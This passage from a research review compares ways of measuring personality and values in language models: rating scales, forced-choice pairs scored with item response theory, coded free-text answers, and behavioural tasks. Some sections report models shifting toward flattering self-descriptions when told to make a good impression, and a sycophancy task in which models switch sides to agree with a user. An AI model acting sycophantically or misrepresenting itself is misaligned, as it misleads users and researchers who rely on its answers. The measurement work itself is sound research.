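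The models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism in both formats. Their ratings for conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly identical, but in the rankings most models scored clearly higher on conscientiousness. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences better and that low extraversion suits a system with no social life.

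But the fixed total could produce both differences by itself. If a model rated each conscientiousness statement only slightly more accurate than the agreeableness statement beside it, its rankings would still favour conscientiousness every time, because ranking turns even a tiny consistent preference into a full point. Similarly, extraversion must score low if the statements next to the extraversion statements usually fit better.

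Their reliability figures are also hard to compare across formats. Both run up to 1:

| Model | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 |

The figure for rankings is the share of the six presentation orders in which the model put a pair of statements in its usual order, so GPT-4o kept to its usual order in about 5.5 of the six. A model that ranked at random would still score about 0.66, and one that always ranked the statements in the order presented would score 0.5.

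The figure for ratings is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap that Sühr and colleagues used, so it measures bias toward one end of the scale, not sensitivity to order. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.333 means an average gap of 4.7 points on a seven-point scale, which suggests that the content of the statements had very little effect on its ratings. This is good reason to distrust those ratings, but the table does not show that rankings are more reliable in general.

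Li and colleagues also say that forced choice is less affected by temperature, but they varied the temperature only for the rankings, so they had no other format to compare. The ranking results for GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o changed noticeably at temperatures above 0.7.

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) tested a newer model on a different question and found that the two formats agreed. It had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either choose one of three ways of handling their emotions or rate all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between a character's traits and its strategies had the same direction in both formats. For example, conscientious characters were less inclined to show what they really felt. These correlations compare characters with each other, so they would not reveal flattery that shifted all 50 characters equally.

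### Thurstonian item response theory

To get more than a ranking from choices, psychologists use item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the probability of each answer from the respondent's trait and the item's properties. The Thurstonian version treats a choice as the result of comparing two hidden quantities.

Each statement has a latent utility for the respondent, which stands for how well it fits. In Okada and colleagues' version, it is

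μ = a × θ

where θ is the respondent's score on the trait that the statement measures, with 0 as the average and 1 as the standard deviation assumed across respondents. The discrimination a says how strongly the statement depends on the trait, and it is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

η = (μ(right) − μ(left)) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the comparison on about the same scale as a single rating. Finally, each pair has six thresholds, κ(1) to κ(6), that divide the range of η into the seven answers:

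P(answer is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(κ(k−1) − η))

Suppose "Get chores done right away" is on the left and "Make friends easily" on the right, both with a discrimination of 1, and the persona scores 0.5 on conscientiousness and 1.5 on extraversion. The utilities are 0.5 and 1.5, so η is (1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.71. With thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the persona has a 55% chance of favouring the right statement, a 22% chance of answering "About the same" and a 23% chance of favouring the left. The researcher knows only the answers, and uses software to find the trait scores, discriminations and thresholds that best account for all of them together.

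If both traits rise by 1, the utilities become 1.5 and 2.5, but the difference is still 1, so the probabilities do not change. The utility model therefore does not by itself solve the problem in the ranking table, but it can detect a shared rise in two ways.

A pair of statements can show the overall level of the traits if the statements differ in discrimination. If the left statement had a discrimination of 0.5, η would go from 0.88 to 1.24. A pair can also show the overall level if one trait raises its statement's utility and the other lowers it, as with "Make friends easily" and "Shirk my duties". When both traits rise by 1, the gap between those utilities widens by 2. But this pair does not prevent socially desirable answers, since the desirability of its statements is 8.07 and 1.03. Matching for desirability therefore rules out the pairs that best show the overall level.

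### Honest and flattering instructions

Okada and colleagues tested their questionnaire on nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They generated 50 personas with known Big Five scores, drawn so that the traits correlated as they do in people, and described each persona in five sentences, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show intensity. Every model played every persona and answered the same 60 statements twice, once as seven-point Likert items and once as 30 pairs.

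They gave each version under two instructions. The HONEST prompt asked the respondent to present itself as it really was, and the FAKE-GOOD prompt asked it to make a really good impression. For each trait, the size of the faking effect is the average shift across personas divided by the standard deviation of the shifts:

d = mean(θ(FAKE-GOOD) − θ(HONEST)) / SD(θ(FAKE-GOOD) − θ(HONEST))

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive d always means a shift in the flattering direction. A shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a d of 2. Because the formula divides by the spread of the shifts, a modest shift that is nearly the same for all personas also produces a large d.

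With Likert items, all nine models shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits, and every effect was significant at the 1% level. Only four of the 45 effects were significant with forced-choice pairs. Okada and colleagues treat a d of up to 0.2 as negligible and one above 0.5 as too large. The Likert effects were consistently large, while most models' effects with pairs were negligible to moderate, although some models still shifted noticeably.

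They also checked that the pairs still measured the traits while reducing faking. Under honest instructions, they correlated the estimated scores with the scores used to build the personas. The correlations were often higher for Likert items, but most of those for pairs were at least 0.50. The comparison slightly favours the Likert format because it collected 60 answers, while the pairs collected 30. They recommend Likert items when nothing encourages the model to present itself favourably, and pairs when something does.

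The arithmetic in the previous section limits what we can conclude from the four-out-of-45 result. In 16 of the 30 pairs both statements are flattering, and in the other 14 both are unflattering, counting calmness as the flattering end of neuroticism. If a model exaggerates all five virtues by the same amount, both utilities in every pair move together, and the exaggeration cancels unless the discriminations differ. The scores can therefore stay almost the same even if the model fakes as hard as before. For the same reason, a persona that truly became kinder, more diligent, more sociable, calmer and more curious by equal amounts would look almost stable.

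The check against the personas' true scores does not rule out that the persona's overall level, meaning its average across traits, was lost. Okada and colleagues generated the personas from correlations in which people with one attractive trait tend to have the others. By a rough calculation from those correlations, a score that perfectly measured each trait relative to the persona's own average, but contained nothing about that average, would still correlate with the true scores at about 0.74. A recovery of 0.50 or even 0.70 is therefore possible without any information about the overall level.

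The experiment also measures how well a model follows an instruction to fake, and nobody gives that instruction at a checkpoint. Okada and colleagues call the experiment a stress test. The spontaneous shift toward socially desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues found is closer to what happens in a probe, and matched pairs would have to reduce that shift too.

### Costs at a checkpoint

Pairs are also open to position and label effects, so a model may favour the left statement regardless of its content. Okada and colleagues randomised which statement went on which side, so that this preference would not consistently favour the same trait. But in a single questionnaire, chance may put eight of a trait's 12 statements on the left and four on the right. Counterbalancing the sides removes this imbalance but requires 60 side copies per checkpoint instead of 30.

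Calibration is a bigger obstacle. Scoring the 30 pairs requires estimates of 60 discrimination parameters and 180 thresholds. Okada and colleagues estimated these by pooling up to 900 completed questionnaires across nine models, 50 personas and two instructions. A researcher who follows one persona through seven checkpoints has only seven questionnaires. The obvious solution is to use the published values.

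Fu, Kyllonen and Tan (2024), in *From Likert to Forced Choice*, point out that users of forced-choice questionnaires commonly assume that a statement has the same parameters in a Likert item as in a pair, and the same parameters in every pair. Borrowing these parameters for a drift study also requires assuming that they hold for a different model and after 30 turns of conversation. If the conversation changed how strongly responses to "Have a vivid imagination" depend on openness, the openness score could change while the persona stayed the same.

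Even with the right parameters, one run of the questionnaire measures a persona only roughly. If every statement had a discrimination of 1 and the other four traits were known exactly, 12 graded comparisons would leave a standard error of about 0.7 on a trait, on a scale where the standard deviation between respondents is 1. The real uncertainty is larger because all five traits must be estimated from the same 30 answers. Scoring also pulls the estimates toward the average of 0, which shrinks real changes along with the noise.

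Pairs of unpleasant items add little to this. Neither "Get back at others" nor "Shirk my duties" describes a kind, hard-working persona, so the accurate answer for a model playing one is "About the same." Li and colleagues did not offer that option in their triplets. When a model refused or ranked all three statements equally, they regenerated the answer until it gave a proper ranking, which they acknowledge may make the results less authentic.

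Pairs are therefore most useful alongside a few balanced Likert items. If conscientiousness rises relative to openness in both formats, socially desirable answering is an unlikely cause. If all the Likert scores improve but the choices within pairs do not change, the model may be giving more socially desirable answers, or the persona may have improved on every trait. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as the replies in the conversation.

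## Free-text answers compared with multiple-choice ones

Rating scales and forced-choice pairs give the model a fixed list of answers. In a free-text probe, the researcher asks an open question, such as "What values guide your decisions here?", and the model answers in its own words. A further step, called coding, turns the answer into a score.

Free-text questions have no options, so the model can't favor one for its label or position. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political mimicry in language models, uses both formats and gives two more reasons for adding open questions: they don't require the model to agree or disagree, and they are closer to how people normally use an assistant. But coding the answers introduces errors that the researcher has to deal with.

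### Three fixed questions

Luo and Laban ask the same three questions at every checkpoint of their SPASM dialogues. One is "What values or principles guide how you make decisions in this situation?" The other two ask how the persona usually copes with stress or uncertainty and what motivates it at this stage of life. The model answers at a temperature of zero.

They never assign the answers to particular traits or values. Instead, an embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the first answer and the current one:

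Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A(0)), E(A(t)))

Here E is the embedding model, applied to the answers given before the conversation and at turn t. Drift is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0.1 when their cosine similarity is 0.9.

Measuring drift as the distance between answer embeddings needs no judge or list of values, but it doesn't show how the answer changed. A cautious persona that becomes ambitious can get the same score as one that becomes generous. The method also assumes that rewording an answer barely changes its embedding. When Luo and Laban changed how the model saw the dialogue history, average drift fell by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. To judge whether 0.04 is a lot, a researcher would need to know how far apart the embeddings of paraphrases are, which they could measure by having the model reword its first answer several times.

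Before the conversation, "this situation" in the first question can only mean the one in the persona's description, but at turn 15 it probably means whatever the two speakers have been discussing. The answer may therefore change because the question now refers to something else. "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" does not depend on the topic in this way.

Researchers can also compare answers with the persona's description instead of with an earlier answer. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote diagnostic questions about each description, such as how comfortable a socially anxious patient feels in crowds. At each turn, they inferred the answers from the dialogue so far, and a judge model marked whether each one matched the description. The score is the share of answers that match, so 51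 matches out of 60 answers (six questions at each of ten turns) would give 0.85. Because the answers are inferred from the dialogue, the method is closer to an observer rating than to a self-report, but a researcher could code a persona's own answers in the same way.

### One item in both formats

Su and colleagues quote two more portraits from the PVQ-40. One begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and measures self-direction. The other begins "She thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally" and measures universalism.

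Suppose a model is playing a school nurse. In the closed format Song and colleagues used, the prompt lists the PVQ's six answer phrases and states that any other wording makes the response invalid. The model answers "Very much like me" to the portrait about equality, which scores 6, and "Like me" to the one about new ideas, which scores 5.

In a second side copy, the researcher asks which values or principles guide the nurse's decisions. The model answers: "Every child who comes through my door gets the same care, whoever their parents are. If the usual approach isn't working, I'll try something else." The scores now depend on the coding rule:

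| Rule | Universalism | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rating, 1 to 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Does the answer mention the value? | Yes | Yes |
| How strongly does it support the value, 1 to 5? | 5 | 3 |
| Is it the main value? | Yes | No |

Universalism comes first in both formats, but the results differ on how much self-direction matters. Both results can be accurate, because the rating shows how the nurse responds when someone brings up creativity, while the open answer shows what the nurse brings up unprompted. A two-sentence answer will leave out most of the ten values, and a value that a persona does not mention may still matter to it.

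A researcher can find out which difference matters by adding an intermediate question, "How important is it to you to think up new ideas?", and letting the model answer freely. The question names the topic, as the portrait does, but offers no options. If the nurse talks warmly about new ideas, the low score came from leaving the topic open. If the answer is still lukewarm, the options probably influenced the closed rating.

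### Errors in the coding step

Researchers usually give the coding to another language model, because people are slow and expensive. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the open answers of models with assigned personas, then compared its results with 100 manual annotations. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.68:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

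With two equally common categories, chance agreement would be 50%, and a κ of 0.68 would mean that the judge and the annotator agreed on 84 of the 100 answers. That level of agreement is respectable for a large sample, but a persona probe may collect only three answers per checkpoint.

Scoring errors also vary along the scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compared two ways of turning generated survey answers with known target ratings back into numbers. A language model recovered the exact rating for 84% of answers about importance and 53% of answers about likelihood. A method based on semantic similarity did so for 38% and 57%. The language model was nearly unbiased at the ends of the scale, but it scored answers with a target of 2 too low by 0.66 on average. If a persona moved from 1 to 2, a model with this bias would register a change of only about a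 third of a point. The similarity method pulled scores toward the middle, which would also shrink real changes.

A model judge can agree with people and still share a bias with the model it is judging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had both people and model judges rate the models' responsiveness. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59, but the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and only 0.18 with the people's. One possible reason is that language models share an idea of what a responsive reply looks like. Using a judge from a different developer may not remove this bias, so people still need to code a sample.

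Human annotators also often disagree about whether an answer's reasoning about values is reasonable, according to *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas. *D2VBench* addresses this by mapping open questions onto multiple-choice formats. It criticises an earlier benchmark, NaVAB, for matching each free answer to one of two opposing reference options, which amounts to a multiple-choice question with the choice made by the coder. A free-text probe with a very coarse coding scheme has the same weakness.

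#### Long answers with many values

A long answer can mention half the values in Schwartz's theory, and coders differ widely in how many they count. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, ran five automatic scorers on the same free answers from 35 model configurations:

| Scorer | Answers with any value (%) | Answers with several values (%) | Same top value as the sentence classifier (%) |
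|---|---|---|---|
| Statement extractor + ValueLlama | 53.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 |
| Statement extractor + classifier | 96.3 | 0.3 | 58.8 |
| Classifier, sentence by sentence | 97.1 | 1.1 | – |
| Classifier, whole text | 97.1 | 12.6 | 82.2 |
| FULCRA | 97.1 | 95.7 | 32.1 |

FULCRA found several values in almost every answer, while the sentence classifier found several in one answer out of 90. On a sample of 200 answers with three annotations each, FULCRA agreed most closely with the human majority. The classifier detects only whether a value is present, whereas ValueLlama and FULCRA also detect whether the text supports or opposes it. An answer that attacks the pursuit of wealth would therefore count as evidence for the value of power with the classifier, but as evidence against it with the other two.

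Coding instructions can also add values that an answer doesn't express. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o label every argument in a long answer with five values from a list of 301. An argument about a single value still gets five labels, and an answer with ten arguments gets 50.

They then scored each value by how early it appears. For each answer that mentions the value, they divided the position of the first argument expressing it by the number of arguments. They averaged these results and put a minus sign in front, so that earlier values score higher. Suppose honesty comes second in all of 100 answers with five arguments each, while privacy comes first in one answer and never appears again. Honesty scores −0.4 and privacy −0.2, so privacy ranks higher although the model almost never mentioned it. Counting how often a value appears would reverse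 the order, but it would also favour models that write long answers. Fixing the answer length, or coding only the main value, reduces the problem.

#### Answers from the assistant

A model with an assigned persona may answer as itself. For example, a model playing a school nurse might be asked what motivates it at this stage of life and reply, "I'm here to help you with whatever you need." A judge who scores only the content would record strong benevolence, even though the model has dropped the persona. Luo and Laban hypothesize that models trained to be helpful slip back toward assistant-like behaviour when they play the person asking for help.

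An embedding would correctly place this answer far from the first one, but it would not show why they differ. It is better to have the judge decide whether the persona or the assistant is speaking before it codes any values, and to report the share of assistant answers separately. If the researcher never assigned a persona, the judge should code the assistant's answer.

#### Answers without a position

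An answer such as "It depends on the child and on the day" takes no side. A judge that must score it from 1 to 5 will probably choose 3, the same score it would give a persona with a moderate view. Chetvergov and colleagues avoid this by treating answers without evidence of a value as missing.

Missing answers should still count against the probe. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, question simulated people about facts such as their age and job, and they faced the problem that someone who evades every question never contradicts themselves. They therefore combine the share of substantive answers, S(coop), with the share of answers free of contradictions, S(nc), in a harmonic mean:

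IC = 2 × S(coop) × S(nc) / (S(coop) + S(nc))

A persona that answers only 10 of 50 questions and never contradicts itself scores 0.33, the harmonic mean of its response rate (0.2) and its consistency (1). Kim and colleagues leave out values and personality because people often have traits that seem to conflict, such as being extraverted and preferring to stay at home. In a value probe, the simplest equivalent is to report the share of codable answers at each checkpoint. If that share falls from 90% to 50%, the averages before and after are based on different sets of answers.

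### Comparisons of the two formats

In an early comparison, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models political questions in multiple-choice form, with and without the option to decline, and in open form. Nair and Wang summarise the result as showing that the models' answers varied with the format. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) varied wording and language as well as format, but according to *GYROval* they found the answers relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

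The two findings need not conflict. A model whose answers fall on the same side in both formats for four out of five questions is fairly consistent overall, but a researcher who relies on the fifth question will get a different answer by changing the format.

Nair and Wang compared value rankings, rather than single answers, across short and long formats. They tested five small open models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. In the short format, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas dataset, such as whether Emma should make her health status public. In the long format, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected their own preferences. The short-format and long-format rankings correlated weakly at all three lengths, although alignment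 training improved the correlation modestly.

The models' short answers also had to be converted into value scores. The dataset links reporting Emma's status to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and not reporting it to self, independence and privacy. An algorithm built to rate players in team games then counts each choice as a win for one of these teams of values. A model that reports her status only out of courage therefore also gets higher scores for the other five values, so part of the mismatch may come from these labels.

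Long answers did not agree well with each other either. Rankings from five arguments matched those from 10 or 20 only weakly, though the 10- and 20-argument rankings were closer to each other. Long answers also agreed less on 63 public-issue questions from the OpinionQA survey dataset than on the dilemmas. Nair and Wang did not collect short answers to the OpinionQA questions, so this result concerns length and topic, not the difference between closed and open formats. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

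Chetvergov and colleagues used the same 5,144 situations in three formats. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, or wrote their own. For each of 17 configurations with complete data, the researchers ranked the ten Schwartz values separately for each format and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it, and then wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control.

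They describe these correlations as exploratory because no configuration had enough codable free answers in all four sets of situations. *GYROval* quotes a much lower median correlation from the same study, 0.04 across 14 configurations, between PVQ-40 answers and free answers to the situations. That comparison changes the content as well as the format, since the PVQ-40 items are descriptions of people and the situations are questions about what to do.

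Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, found closer agreement. Their simulated people rated themselves on 18 Likert items, chose between fixed options in 30 scenarios, and answered 18 open prompts that a judge model scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average correlation with the Likert ratings for three groups of personas:

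| Personas | Fixed-choice scenarios | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75 public figures and fictional characters | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 100 users from WildChat conversations | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 100 users from LMSYS conversations | 0.69 | 0.59 |

These correlations are not affected by differences in level and spread. A coefficient that is lowered by such differences drops to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.42 for the open answers, partly because their scores are more compressed. A persona can therefore keep its place relative to others while its open answers score clearly differently from its ratings.

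### The dispute about the direction of the effect

Researchers also disagree about whether closed questions exaggerate a model's positions or flatten them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers were close to random after correcting for the effects of order and labels. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment effects were stronger without closed options. *GYROval* contrasts the two results, treating the first as a sign of deflated scores and the second as a sign of inflated ones.

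The two studies made different comparisons, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared closed answers before and after a correction, which doesn't directly test open answers. If closed answers reflect little besides habits of choosing options by their order or label, effects could easily look stronger without the options, as Kabir and colleagues found. Both results would then mean that closed questions obscure part of the signal.

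There is little evidence that free-text answers are more neutral than multiple-choice ones. In a spot check for CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values, five of GPT-4's six free-text answers favoured neither side. If this is typical, multiple-choice questions might make a model's preferences look stronger than they are, because the model has to choose one side even when it would have explained both. When it always chooses the same side, a slight preference becomes an extreme score.

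Shen and colleagues compared scoring methods on the World Values Survey and found unstable answers from all ten models they tested. The most robust method was sequence perplexity, which measures how predictable the text of each answer is to the model. This result contradicts earlier work that recommended free text, so removing the options does not guarantee a steadier measurement.

### Telling a real difference from coding noise

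Noise lowers a correlation even if two formats measure exactly the same thing. Psychologists describe this with a standard formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability A × reliability B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that does not come from noise. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.9, the coded answers have a reliability of 0.6, and their true correlation is 0.8, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.59.

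Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower correlations of their open answers to judge noise. If the scenario scores were free of noise and both formats had the same true correlation with the ratings, the observed gap would imply that the open answers had a reliability of (0.71/0.80)² = 0.79 for the public figures and characters, and of 0.72 and 0.73 for the other two groups. These are ordinary reliabilities, so noise could explain the whole gap. Some of the noise may also come from the number of questions, because the study used 30 scenarios but only 18 open prompts, and fewer questions give noisier scores. The scenarios also share a closed format with the ratings, which could have raised their correlation.

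The same calculation for Chetvergov and colleagues, with the rating–choice correlation as the benchmark, gives (0.43/0.73)² = 0.35, so noise would have to account for about two thirds of the variation in the free-text scores. This is possible given how much the five scorers disagreed, but the benchmark may be too high. Ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, so an error in coding one of them affects both rankings in the same way. The free answers are new texts, so errors in coding them are separate.

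The formula only covers random errors. A judge that always mistakes politeness for conformity will make the same mistake every time, and averaging three of its scores will not help. Researchers can run several checks before they conclude that two formats measure different things:

- Ask the open question twice. If the two sets of coded answers do not agree with each other, they cannot agree well with anything else. OLMo, one of the models that Nair and Wang tested, gave inconsistent long answers at a temperature of 0.9, and its short and long answers also correlated weakly.
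- Have a model write answers that express a known rating, and check whether the judge recovers it.
- Code the same answers with a second judge and a sample of them by hand. If the gap between formats changes greatly with the coder, the coder is probably responsible.
- Ask the intermediate question that names the topic but offers no options. If the gap closes, the two original questions probably differed in what they asked about.

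Chetvergov and colleagues also designed a test that needs no coder. They showed each model its own earlier free answer next to each prewritten response, in both orders, and asked it to choose. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the other response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median effect was 0.79, and all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answers, often even when the scorer had found a different value profile in those answers.

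This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the coding and that the free answers express a preference. But a model might also choose its own answer because it recognises the style. A researcher could test this by having the model rewrite the prewritten responses in its own words before it compares them.

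## Self-ratings compared with behaviour

A free-text answer is still a model's description of itself. Researchers who measure a persona usually want to know how the model will behave, such as how kindly it will treat the next user or how readily it will take a risk. Whether a questionnaire score predicts this behaviour depends on how they measure it, how specific the items are, and whether the model's ratings are still in its context when it acts.

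### Four measures of behaviour

Some researchers borrow tasks from laboratory psychology. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards win points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards means taking more risk. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, they gave a model a moral dilemma, repeated the dilemma with an opposing opinion from a user, and recorded whether the model switched sides.

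Situational judgement items are closer to everyday chatbot use than card-turning tasks, because each one describes a realistic dilemma with two possible actions, only one of which fits the trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) includes one about a user whose sister owes them $500 and has just lost her job. Advising the user to give her more time shows more empathy than advising them to ask for the money now. The model replies in its own words, and a judge model classifies which action it recommended.

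Researchers can also compare a chatbot's self-ratings with ratings from the people who talk to it. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had users complete a task with a chatbot and then rate its personality on a questionnaire that the chatbot had also filled in about itself. User ratings draw on everything the chatbot wrote, but two users may judge the same conversation differently.

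The fourth measure, which Song and colleagues used, is the probability that the model assigns to prepared replies, each linked to a value or trait. It does not require the model to write anything.

### Questionnaires and reply probabilities

Song and colleagues took their replies from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions with five prepared replies each. The questions come from Reddit, the advice column Dear Abby and conversations with chatbots. The dataset's developers recruited 681 people, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and also filled in the PVQ-21 and BFI-10 questionnaires. A reply counted as benevolent if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' benevolence scores.

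For each reply r to a question s, Song and colleagues calculated log P(r | s), the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. The score for a construct c is

score(c) = (1/|S(c)|) × Σₛ (1/|R(c,s)|) × Σᵣ log P(r | s)

where S(c) is the set of questions that have at least one reply linked to c, and R(c,s) is the set of those replies to question s. Suppose one question has two benevolent replies with log-probabilities of −80 and −100, and another has a single one at −60. The averages for the two questions are −90 and −60, so the score for benevolence is −75. The construct with the highest score ranks first.

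As a plausibility check on the five prepared replies, each model wrote ten replies of its own to each question, and all 15 were ranked by probability. The best prepared reply typically ranked fourth.

They then calculated the rank correlations for the eight models:

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and replies | BFI-44 and BFI-10 | BFI-44 and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
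| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | 0.89 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

In all eight models, the two values questionnaires agreed better with each other than the PVQ-40 did with the replies. The same was true of the personality questionnaires in every model except Qwen 3 235B, whose BFI-44 ranking nearly matched its replies and hardly resembled its BFI-10 ranking. The short questionnaires matched the replies no better than the long ones, with average correlations of 0.28 for the PVQ-21 and 0.11 for the BFI-10.

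The probability scores also depend on reply length, since every additional word lowers a reply's log-probability. A value whose replies happen to be long will therefore score low in any model. All eight models ranked hedonism lower and power higher by reply probability than on the PVQ-40, which could reflect the models or the set of replies. When Song and colleagues corrected for length by using the log-probability per token, the questionnaires still agreed significantly better with each other than with the replies. Some questions also have more predictable answers than others, and this correction doesn't remove that difference. Subtracting the average score of the five replies to the same question would.

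The study also measured how consistent the answers were within each construct, using η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in item scores that the construct accounts for. For the self-ratings, η² averaged 0.53 on the PVQ-40 and 0.49 on the BFI-44, while random labels would give 0.23 and 0.09. For the reply probabilities, it was no higher than with random labels. A bias toward one end of the scale cannot explain the PVQ result, because it would raise every item alike.

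When Song and colleagues replaced the models' probabilities with people's similarity ratings of the same replies, the ten values accounted for 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. The replies carry some information about values that the models' probabilities did not reflect. But 8.4% is far below the 53% for the PVQ-40, so even a model whose probabilities matched people's judgements would have looked much less consistent on the replies.

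Song and colleagues used the same people as a comparison group for the main result. They divided them into five groups, estimated the links between replies and constructs from four, and tested those links on the fifth. People gave higher similarity ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, so for people the questionnaires and the ratings of replies do measure something in common. However, judging whether a reply resembles one's own thinking is itself a kind of self-report, so the human test compares two self-reports, while the model test compares a self-report with the text the models are likely to produce.

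### Items that are easy to recognise

Song and colleagues think that models answer questionnaires consistently because it is obvious what the items measure. For example, the word "forgiving" in the BFI item about having "a forgiving nature" comes close to defining agreeableness. By contrast, one of the Value Portrait items linked to agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

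To test this, they showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a construct and asked whether the item measures it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every correct match and reports no false ones. The average F1 was 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for Value Portrait. Larger models recognised questionnaire items better but had no advantage on Value Portrait's replies. Part of the gap in F1 may come from the Value Portrait dataset, because a correlation of 0.30 among raters can link a reply to a value that a careful reader would not find in the text.

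Song and colleagues tested this more directly by rewriting all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make the construct less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the rewritten items, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24 on the BFI-44, with drops in all eight models, but only from 0.53 to 0.43 on the PVQ-40, with drops in five. The rankings from the disguised questionnaires also agreed better with the replies on average.

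The rewriting only partly disguised the items, since the F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40. It may also have made them worse. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in the room, so even a respondent with a perfectly stable character would answer the new items less consistently. Comparing people's answers to both versions would show how much of the drop in consistency comes from the new wording.

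Instruction tuning, a form of alignment training, raised the average η² on the original PVQ-40 items from 0.42 to 0.61 across four pairs of models tested before and after tuning. On the disguised items, η² stayed at 0.45. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable constructs rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but not in the ways the PVQ-40 indicated.

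### What a persona prompt changes

Han and colleagues tested whether self-ratings predict choices within each model. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then measured risk-taking, social bias, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty. Each model completed everything 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

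Larger models did somewhat better. The links between self-ratings and behaviour ran in the expected direction 82% of the time for Qwen3-235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

This test was hard to pass because the 27 runs of a model differ only in temperature, general system prompt and random sampling, so its self-ratings may vary without any real difference in character. Similarly, we would not expect small fluctuations in one person's extraversion score to predict how many cards that person turns over.

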